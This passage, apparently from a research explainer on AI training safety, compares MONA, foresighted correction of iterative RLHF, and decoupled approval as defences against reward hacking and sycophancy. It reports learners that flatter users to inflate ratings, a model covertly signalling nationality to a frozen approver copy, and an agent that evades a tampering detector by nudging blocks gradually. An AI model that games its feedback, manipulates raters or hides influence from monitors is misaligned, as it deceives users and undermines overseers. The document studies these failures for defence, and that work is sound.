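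The researchers designed these small settings to encourage hacking. The results show that cutting the flow of credit between steps can remove a multi-step strategy even when the overseer can't detect it, but they don't show how often such strategies would arise in practice.

### What MONA can't prevent

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve sycophancy within a single answer. In the running example, a MONA learner would still flatter someone who is already flattered, unless the overseer's approval favoured candour by more than 0.2 points.

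However, an overseer's approval can distinguish the flatterer from the demanding tutor, which no regret computed from the ratings can do, because the two have the same ratings. An overseer who knows what the answers are for can approve of difficult explanations and disapprove of flattery. If the overseer values a difficult explanation at more than 0.2 points above an easy one, a MONA tutor will give the difficult one even to a pupil who doesn't yet like it.

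MONA's main drawback is that a system won't learn strategies the overseer doesn't understand, even very good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who approved only of moves that made sense to them would probably have discouraged it. The developer also has to choose steps small enough to judge properly. The researchers developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

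The protection also depends on where approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary, an idea related to decoupled approval. The model learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. It had no reason to cooperate with its future self, but it could still gain by influencing the copy. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a warning about hindsight feedback, such as the simulated consequences that Liang and colleagues show to raters. Such feedback again rewards a system for how its early steps affect later judgments.

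### Whether approval is safer than reward

Alignment researchers disagree about whether the benefits of myopic training outweigh its drawbacks. Critics say it makes the overseer's job much harder. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only has to recognise a good result, and the training algorithm identifies which actions led to it. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge an action before seeing its result. Judging a speech from the draft, or a business idea before anyone has tried it, takes considerably more ability than judging it by how it turned out.

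Critics also argue that myopic training doesn't in itself change which behaviour scores best. For any approval function M(s, a), there is a reward function that makes a far-sighted learner choose the same actions, namely

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′),

where s′ is the next state and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Take the ratings in the running example as M and set γ to 0.9. A candid answer to an unflattered person earns 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.06, and a flattering one earns 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.41. A far-sighted learner with these rewards stays candid, exactly like a myopic learner with the original ratings. The subtracted term charges it in advance for the higher ratings that a flattered person would give.

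Conversely, a myopic learner behaves like a far-sighted one if its overseer approves of each answer according to the ratings the overseer expects to follow it. If the overseer adds the expected next rating to the current one, flattery scores 1.3 and candour 1.2, as they do for the two-round planner. The safety of myopic training therefore depends on how the overseer decides what to approve.

Defenders reply that mistakes in approval do less harm than mistakes in reward. A far-sighted learner can look for any sequence of actions that ends in a wrongly high reward, so a single mistake can shape its behaviour over many steps. With approval, the overseer would have to endorse every step in that sequence. An overseer who disapproves of flattery when they see it will reject the first flattering answer, even if they would have been pleased with the eventual ratings.

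This reply is convincing if the overseer's mistakes are largely independent, but they may not be. An overseer who wrongly believes that contented users are well served will approve every flattering answer for the same reason. Critics add that an overseer who must predict a long plan in detail may be persuaded by the plan while imagining it. If the overseer waits for the whole exchange before approving each step, a persuasive ending can win approval for all the earlier steps. The loan experiment with the frozen copy shows a similar failure, though without a human overseer.

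Some of the disagreement is about how myopic training affects a system's reasoning. Rewarding only the next step doesn't stop a capable model from thinking many steps ahead, since thinking ahead may be the best way to predict what the overseer will approve of. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for long-term strategies, and that a model could still pursue such strategies because of what it learned elsewhere in training.

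This leaves a limited but useful case for myopic training when the system can influence its rater. It works best if the approval comes from someone the system hasn't already influenced, and if that person judges the answer itself rather than the ratings it is likely to produce.

### When the system shapes its own reward model

In many training procedures, the system can change its scorer even if the human raters never change. In iterative RLHF, developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on judgments of the system's latest outputs, so those outputs affect how the reward model scores later ones. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that a myopic system does badly because it ignores this effect.

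Let θ stand for the settings of the system, which they call the policy, and φ for those of the reward model. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average score minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. L(θ, φ) is the reward model's error on the policy's outputs, plus a term that discourages extreme settings. After retraining, the reward model has the settings φ*(θ) that minimise L. A policy that takes this into account maximises

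F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

Changing θ affects F directly and also through the reward model, so by the chain rule

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the parameter-steering term. To calculate it, they use the fact that the derivative of L with respect to φ is zero at the best fit. Differentiating that condition with respect to θ gives

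dφ*/dθ = −(L_φφ)⁻¹ L_φθ,

where L_φφ measures how sharply the error rises as the reward model moves away from its best fit, and L_φθ how strongly a change in the policy pulls on that fit.

This split of the gradient resembles the earlier decomposition of policy regret into external regret plus a correction, D. External regret and the standard gradient both hold the scorer fixed, and the other terms account for how the scorer would change if the learner acted differently. The parallel is loose, since a gradient describes small changes to a policy and regret compares whole courses of action.

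This invented example shows what a myopic policy misses. Let y be the amount of reassurance in an answer, and let the answer's true value be y(4 − y), which is highest at y = 2. The reward model can only multiply y by a weight w, so it cannot represent this curve. Retraining on the current answers sets w to 4 − y, which scores those answers correctly. At y = 2, the model gives a score of 4, but it predicts 6 for y = 3, where the true value is 3. The policy therefore adds more reassurance. Retraining at y = 3 lowers w to 1, but the score still rises with y, so the policy stops only at y = 4, where w and the true value are both zero.

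The standard gradient here is 4 − y. The steering term is y × (−1) = −y, because one more unit of reassurance lowers the refitted weight by 1. Their sum is 4 − 2y, which is zero at the true optimum, y = 2.

Gauthier and colleagues call the failure alignment collapse. The policy exploits errors in the reward model, and by the time retraining has corrected one error, the policy has moved on to another. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the steering term to the policy's objective. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the approximation for a single output is

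−(r − U) × (the squared length of the gradient of r),

where r is the output's current score and U its true utility. It penalises outputs that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates. Since U is normally unknown, they also propose a "lookahead" version, which estimates the error from how much the score changed between two successive versions of the reward model.

### Testing the correction

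One simulation used a linear reward model and had the policy choose a point in 50 dimensions, only three of which affected true utility. Under standard training, the policy increasingly used the 47 irrelevant dimensions to raise its score, and true utility fell. With the correction, the policy came close to the best point. A second simulation used ten dimensions and a small neural network as the reward model. Over 4,000 rounds of retraining, the standard policy first improved and then drifted away from the optimum, while the corrected policy converged near it. The result held in five repetitions.

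The correction in both simulations used the true utility, which a real developer wouldn't have. Two simpler changes also largely prevented the collapse in the second simulation. One was using a much larger reward model, and the other was keeping all past training data instead of only the most recent. This suggests that the collapse came from a reward model that was too weak or trained on too little of the past data, as well as from a myopic policy.

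Gauthier and colleagues then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the model wrote eight candidate answers, and training reinforced the one with the highest score, with or without a correction to the score. They used a frozen copy of the original model in place of human preferences. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

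| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First model's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Correction with true preferences against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

A developer who doesn't know the true preferences could use only the lookahead version, and its advantage is modest. If the two models were equally likely to win, the probability of a result at least this good would be about 0.03 on a one-sided test. All the training runs used a single random seed, so another run might have come out differently.

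It is also unclear what the models learned. The frozen copy favoured answers to which it assigned high probability, and these are not necessarily truthful. The more successful correction may therefore have helped partly by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. It also led the model to decline some questions that it answered correctly after standard training, such as which vaccines permanently modify DNA. The judge was instructed to penalise confident falsehoods, so it may have scored evasive answers higher than incorrect ones.

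### A scorer with no fixed anchor

Krueger et al. and Farquhar et al. want to stop a system from taking account of its effect on its future scorer, while Gauthier et al. want it to do so. The two positions are compatible because the scorers differ. In all the experiments by Gauthier et al., retraining moves the reward model towards preferences that the policy can't change.

Such an anchor makes foresight safe under fairly simple conditions. Suppose the reward model minimises squared error and can shift all its scores by the same amount without penalty. At the best fit, its errors on the policy's own outputs then average zero, so the average score equals the average true utility. A policy that anticipates retraining can therefore raise its average refitted score only by producing outputs with higher average true utility. This result follows from least squares and doesn't extend directly to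 reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no natural zero.

The same argument gives a different result if a person supplies the ratings and the policy's answers change that person. The average refitted score then equals the average rating the person gives after being changed by the policy. Maximising that score amounts to maximising the total used to calculate policy regret, which in the running example means constant flattery.

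In the reassurance example, the steering term changes sign if people grow fonder of reassurance the more they get. Suppose the weight after retraining is 4 + 0.5y instead of 4 − y. The steering term is then +0.5y. At y = 2, the standard gradient is 5 and the full gradient is 6, so foresight strengthens the push towards more reassurance. With the fixed utility, foresight reduced the gradient at the same point from 2 to zero. The steering term corrects errors when giving more of something lowers its weight in the refitted scorer, but it rewards inflating the score when giving more raises that weight.

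Gauthier and colleagues describe the term's general form as a bonus for outputs that push the reward model towards overrating them, and its squared-error approximation as a penalty on outputs that the reward model already overrates. The general form favours any output that will raise future scores. Training on an output moves its score towards U, so if U is fixed, the output's own score can rise only if it was too low. The approximation includes only this effect on the output's own score. The exact term also includes the effect on other outputs, so a good long answer could receive a bonus for raising the scores of all long answers, including bad ones.

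The lookahead version would be the most prone to error when the person changes, because it treats a rising score as a sign that the reward model had underrated an output. In the language-model experiment, it got the direction of the error right for about 93% of candidate answers, but the frozen copy's preferences never changed. Suppose instead that a reward model learns from an unflattered person that flattery is worth 0.4, and learns after a period of flattery that it is worth 0.9. The lookahead correction would treat the increase of 0.5 as an earlier underestimate and give flattery a bonus.

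For the correction to penalise flattery, a developer would have to take U from someone the system hasn't influenced. If U is the unflattered person's rating of 0.4, a refitted score of 0.9 overestimates it by 0.5, and the correction penalises that overestimate.

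## Decoupled feedback and its relation to the two regrets

Decoupled feedback is one attempt to provide training ratings that the learner hasn't influenced. The developer arranges the feedback so that the action the learner executes doesn't determine the rating used to train it. The idea comes from research on learners whose reward signal can go wrong.

### True and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model the problem as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary decision process, but two reward functions. The true reward Ṙ(s) measures how good state s really is. The learner sees only the observed reward,

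R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where the corruption function C_s can replace the true value with any other and may differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the highest possible reading. The model also covers a supervisor whom the learner has deceived or improperly influenced. For a chatbot, the state includes the person, and the observed reward is the rating.

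Everitt and colleagues define regret as the highest expected total true reward any policy could have collected, minus the learner's own. As in policy regret, each alternative policy is followed from the first round, but only true rewards count, so a learner can't lower its regret by inflating the ratings. If the unflattered person's ratings are the true rewards in the running example, a learner that always flatters has a regret of 20, however high the ratings it receives.

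Someone still has to decide what the true reward is. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discuss a personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback. They take the true reward to be the user's satisfaction according to their idealised preferences before any manipulation, and treat any difference between those preferences and the reported ones as corruption. This definition settles which version of the person does the scoring, and it works well for the flattered person and for Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist. But a pupil's later liking for difficult explanations may also count as corruption, depending on what we take the pupil's idealised preferences to be.

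### Why the ratings can't reveal their own corruption

Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any learner could have. Their proof pairs each environment with another that has the opposite true rewards but the same observed rewards.

For example, suppose a learner can only be candid or flattering. In one environment, a candid answer is truly worth 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4. In a second environment, these values are swapped, but the corruption also differs, so the person gives the same ratings as in the first. The learner therefore behaves identically in both. If it flatters in n of 100 rounds, its regret is 0.2n in the first environment and 20 − 0.2n in the second. The two regrets add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more.

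Limiting the corruption is not enough to prevent high regret. Suppose the learner can move freely between states, most states have good rewards, and at most two are corrupt. A learner that maximises observed reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per round, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. A learner that tries to infer the true rewards can do just as badly.

According to Everitt and colleagues, the failure occurs because the learner can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state gives a high reading, nothing the learner observes in other states can contradict that reading. In their decoupled version of the process, a learner in state s receives a rating of a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s.

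Suppose the learner knows that at most q states distort the ratings it receives while in them. It can then work out the true reward of a state s′ if it can observe s′ from a state it knows to be safe, or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the observations can be wrong, so the majority is right. If one of these conditions holds for every state, and the learner can always get from any state to any other, it can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time and achieve sublinear regret.

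The majority vote cannot settle the rating in the running example, because the unflattered, flattered and dulled versions of the person rate candour at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. No two agree, so at least two must be wrong. A developer who knows that the unflattered state is safe can instead collect all the ratings there. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which a supervisor carefully evaluates situations while the learner is back in the laboratory. They consider this more reliable than inferring rewards from a supervisor's actions, because those actions mostly give information about states close to the current one.

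They also offer a fallback for learners that can't get such data. The learner chooses at random among all the states with a high observed reward, in the hope that few of them are corrupt. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, the average regret is at most about 0.06 per round. With one corrupt state out of three, the bound rises to 0.82, so the method offers little protection when the learner has only a few options.

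### Rating an answer the learner didn't give

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a training method. Tampering here means interfering with the process that produces the feedback. Like MONA, the method is myopic and relies on a supervisor to judge an action's long-term consequences. Each round has four steps:

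1. The learner draws an action a from its current policy and executes it.
2. It draws a second action k, the query, from the same policy and independently of a.
3. The supervisor rates k, and the learner receives that rating, which a may have corrupted.
4. The learner uses the rating to make k more or less probable in future.

Let π(k | s) be the probability that the policy chooses k in state s, θ the policy's settings, and d the rating received. The update is

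new θ = θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s),

where α is the step size and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which θ has to move to make k more probable.

The guarantee assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query. In symbols, d = δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval and c depends on the state that the executed action produced, but not on k. Apart from the step size, the average update is then

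E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The corruption term splits into a product because the learner drew a and k independently. Its second factor is zero, since

sum over k of π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = sum over k of ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and a reward c common to all actions cancels out of the average update, leaving only true approval. A large c still makes individual updates noisier.

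In ordinary training, k and a are the same action. If a tampering action raises c, the learner then receives the higher rating exactly when it is learning about that action, so the product no longer splits. A developer could also prevent this by having the supervisor rate every proposed action before the learner executes it. Decoupling has a similar effect without making the learner wait. The supervisor does not have to recognise tampering in either arrangement.

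### Experiments with movable rewards

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated environment that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. In the main task, an agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The distance between two blocks in the room encodes the feedback the agent receives, so the agent can change that feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback received differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

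| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with secure access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

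Most of the improvement came from myopic approval. Agents trained this way tampered if they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but did not go out of their way to reach them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to 6% in the policy-gradient version, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

The detector did worse. It caught all the tampering in a test on a separate agent, but the agent trained against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

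These experiments gave decoupled approval favourable conditions. The supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. The blocks also came close to satisfying the method's assumption, because moving the base block of a pair shifts every later reading by the same amount, whatever number the supervisor tries to convey. Uesato and colleagues say that the assumption doesn't hold exactly even in REALab, so the results suggest that the method can tolerate some violations. They don't show what happens when the corruption is a change in someone's preferences.

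### The same rater for every query

In the running example, an answer changes the person only after they have rated it. Decoupled approval is designed to deal with a faster effect, so suppose instead that the executed answer changes the person before they rate anything. In ordinary training, a flattered person then rates flattery at 0.9, an unflattered person rates candour at 0.6, and the learner always moves towards flattery.

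With decoupled approval, the person receives the executed answer and then rates the query. Let p be the probability of a flattering answer. The table shows the average rating of each kind of query for the running example and for two invented cases where flattery raises all ratings equally.

| Effect of executed flattery | Ordinary training: candour, flattery | Decoupled approval: candour, flattery | Candour's lead with decoupling |
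|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 to every rating | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2p, 0.4 + 0.2p | 0.2 |
| Adds 0.3 to every rating | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.3p, 0.4 + 0.3p | 0.2 |
| Adds 0.1 to candour and 0.5 to flattery | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.1p, 0.4 + 0.5p | 0.2 − 0.4p |

In ordinary training, a uniform shift of 0.2 cancels candour's advantage, and any larger shift makes flattery look better. With decoupling, candour stays 0.2 ahead whatever the size of the uniform shift. But in the running example, flattery raises its own rating by 0.4 more than it raises candour's, so a flattered person prefers flattery and the guarantee fails.

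The averages in the last row are the same ones that gave external regret its tipping point at p = 0.5. They match because we can treat the queries as the learner's choices and the executed answers as a fixed history. Decoupled approval then compares alternatives as external regret does, as judged by the rater that the learner actually produced. The outcome again depends on how the learner starts, but this improves on ordinary training, which favours flattery from any starting point.

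Policy regret gives a different result, because constant flattery would have changed the rater. If flattery adds 0.3 to every rating, a learner that always flatters observes 70 points over 100 rounds, while a candid one observes 60. The candid learner has a policy regret of 10 on the observed ratings but no regret on true approval. Decoupled approval leads to candour here because it ignores the 0.3 points that influence would have added to each rating.

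Uesato and colleagues call their assumption too strong for many real settings. They worry about self-aggrandising actions, which raise the ratings of queries about those same actions, as flattery does in the running example. They suspect the method can still work if the learner is unlikely enough to choose such an action. The running example supports this, since candour keeps its lead while p is below 0.5, but the limit depends on the true difference. If an unflattered person preferred candour by only 0.04, and flattery still raised its own rating by 0.4 more than candour's, candour would keep its lead only while p was below 0.1.

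### A rater the learner can't reach

A developer can go further and take the ratings from someone other than the user. If this evaluator never sees the executed answers and rates each query independently of the learner's past actions, the evaluator is an oblivious rater, so the two regrets coincide.

For example, if the evaluator rates as the unflattered person would, a learner that is always candid has no external regret and no policy regret, just as when that person scored every round. The evaluator's standards may still drift for reasons unrelated to the learner.

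Keeping the evaluator away from the user isn't enough for this result, because the learner can also affect the ratings by changing what the evaluator judges. If it has flattered a user for weeks, the user may start asking for praise instead of advice. An evaluator who reads those requests and tries to judge what suits this user may rate flattery higher, even though the learner has never influenced the evaluator. The loss again depends on earlier answers, so the two regrets can differ.

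The queries can also influence the evaluator who reads them. One flattering answer may have little effect, but a person who rates the same system's answers every day for months can come to like its manner. The developer's own evaluator would then be an adaptive rater too. Using a new evaluator for each query would prevent this, but would lose whatever skill evaluators gain with practice.

### What an outside rater can't judge

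An evaluator who is independent of the user may lack relevant knowledge. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupled approval may be harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine the consequences of an action the learner didn't take. An outside evaluator may also not know, for example, that a user who asks about fasting has diabetes. If the evaluator approves of dangerous advice, the learner can have no regret on the evaluator's ratings and still harm the user.

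An answer can also mislead the evaluator while they are reading it, since a confident tone or a false claim can raise the answer's own rating. Decoupling the executed answer from the query doesn't help with this. External and policy regret still coincide if the effect ends with the rating, but both are then calculated from a mistaken loss. The frozen copy that supplied approval in MONA's loan experiment could be influenced in the same way.

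A different problem arises when the user changes for the better. In the example of the pupil who comes to value difficult explanations, an evaluator who rates every round as if the pupil were a beginner leaves out the benefit of practice. The demanding tutor then scores worse on both regrets than a tutor who keeps explanations easy.

The developer could tell the evaluator how the pupil is progressing. The ratings would then reflect the value of the practice, but they would also depend on the tutor's earlier explanations, so external regret and policy regret would differ again. An evaluator could avoid this by rating difficult explanations higher from the start because of what they lead to, but would have to judge correctly, before seeing any results, which changes will be good for the pupil.

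### Conditions for an independent probe

Kim and colleagues give precise conditions for a separate evaluator whose task is to estimate how each option would perform on its own history. After each round, the evaluator tests one option, drawn with the learner's current probabilities. They call this test a probe, and their guarantee requires the following:

- The evaluator uses no actions or results from the learner's dealings with the user, and its random choices are independent of the learner's.
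- Changing what the learner does with the user wouldn't change any part of the evaluation.
- Probing doesn't change how the user responds.
- The probe's average result equals the loss that the tested option would have had in that round if the learner had used it from the start.
- An answer stops affecting the user's ratings after m rounds.

Decoupled approval breaks the first two conditions if the person who rates the queries also receives the executed answers, even if the query and the executed answer are drawn independently in each round. Kim and colleagues show why with a two-round example, which we can adapt to a person who marks down any repetition. Suppose the learner tosses a coin in round 1 to choose between candour and flattery, then gives the same kind of answer in round 2. The executed answer in round 2 is always a repetition, but a query chosen by a second coin toss would be a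 repetition only half the time. Average ratings of queries would therefore understate the learner's loss.

When the conditions hold, Kim and colleagues use the probes to guide the lazy form of exponential weights, which changes its action only occasionally. With K options, the policy regret is at most

2√(ln K × (KT/2 + m(T − 1))).

For three options, m = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.033 per round. The bound was about 0.022 when the learner saw every option's loss, and 0.26 when it used mini-batching on the user's ratings alone. Human evaluators are expensive, so a developer may prefer to probe only some rounds. Probing one round in ten on average, chosen at random, raises the bound to about 0.084.

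Kim and colleagues also compared these kinds of feedback on stored results from language models that wrote database queries. Learning from one probe per round led to more excess loss than seeing every option's result, and about as much as learning from the deployed results alone. Earlier choices had no effect on later results in these tests, so there was no influence for independent probes to avoid.

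Under the fourth condition, the probes measure the same thing as policy regret. In the running example with its original timing, the evaluator could test flattery by giving a new participant two flattering answers and recording the rating of the second, which is 0.9. The same test with candid answers gives 0.6. If participants respond as the user would, these probes are accurate from round 2 on, and the learner settles on flattery. The two regrets still differ because the user continues to change in response to the learner.

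An outside evaluator who always rates flattery at 0.4 would be a poor probe of this kind, with an error of 0.5. According to Kim and colleagues, an error can add up to twice its size to the regret bound in every round, so this one would make the guarantee meaningless. If the developer defines the loss as the evaluator's ratings, 0.4 is correct by definition, and the learner that settles on candour has no external or policy regret.
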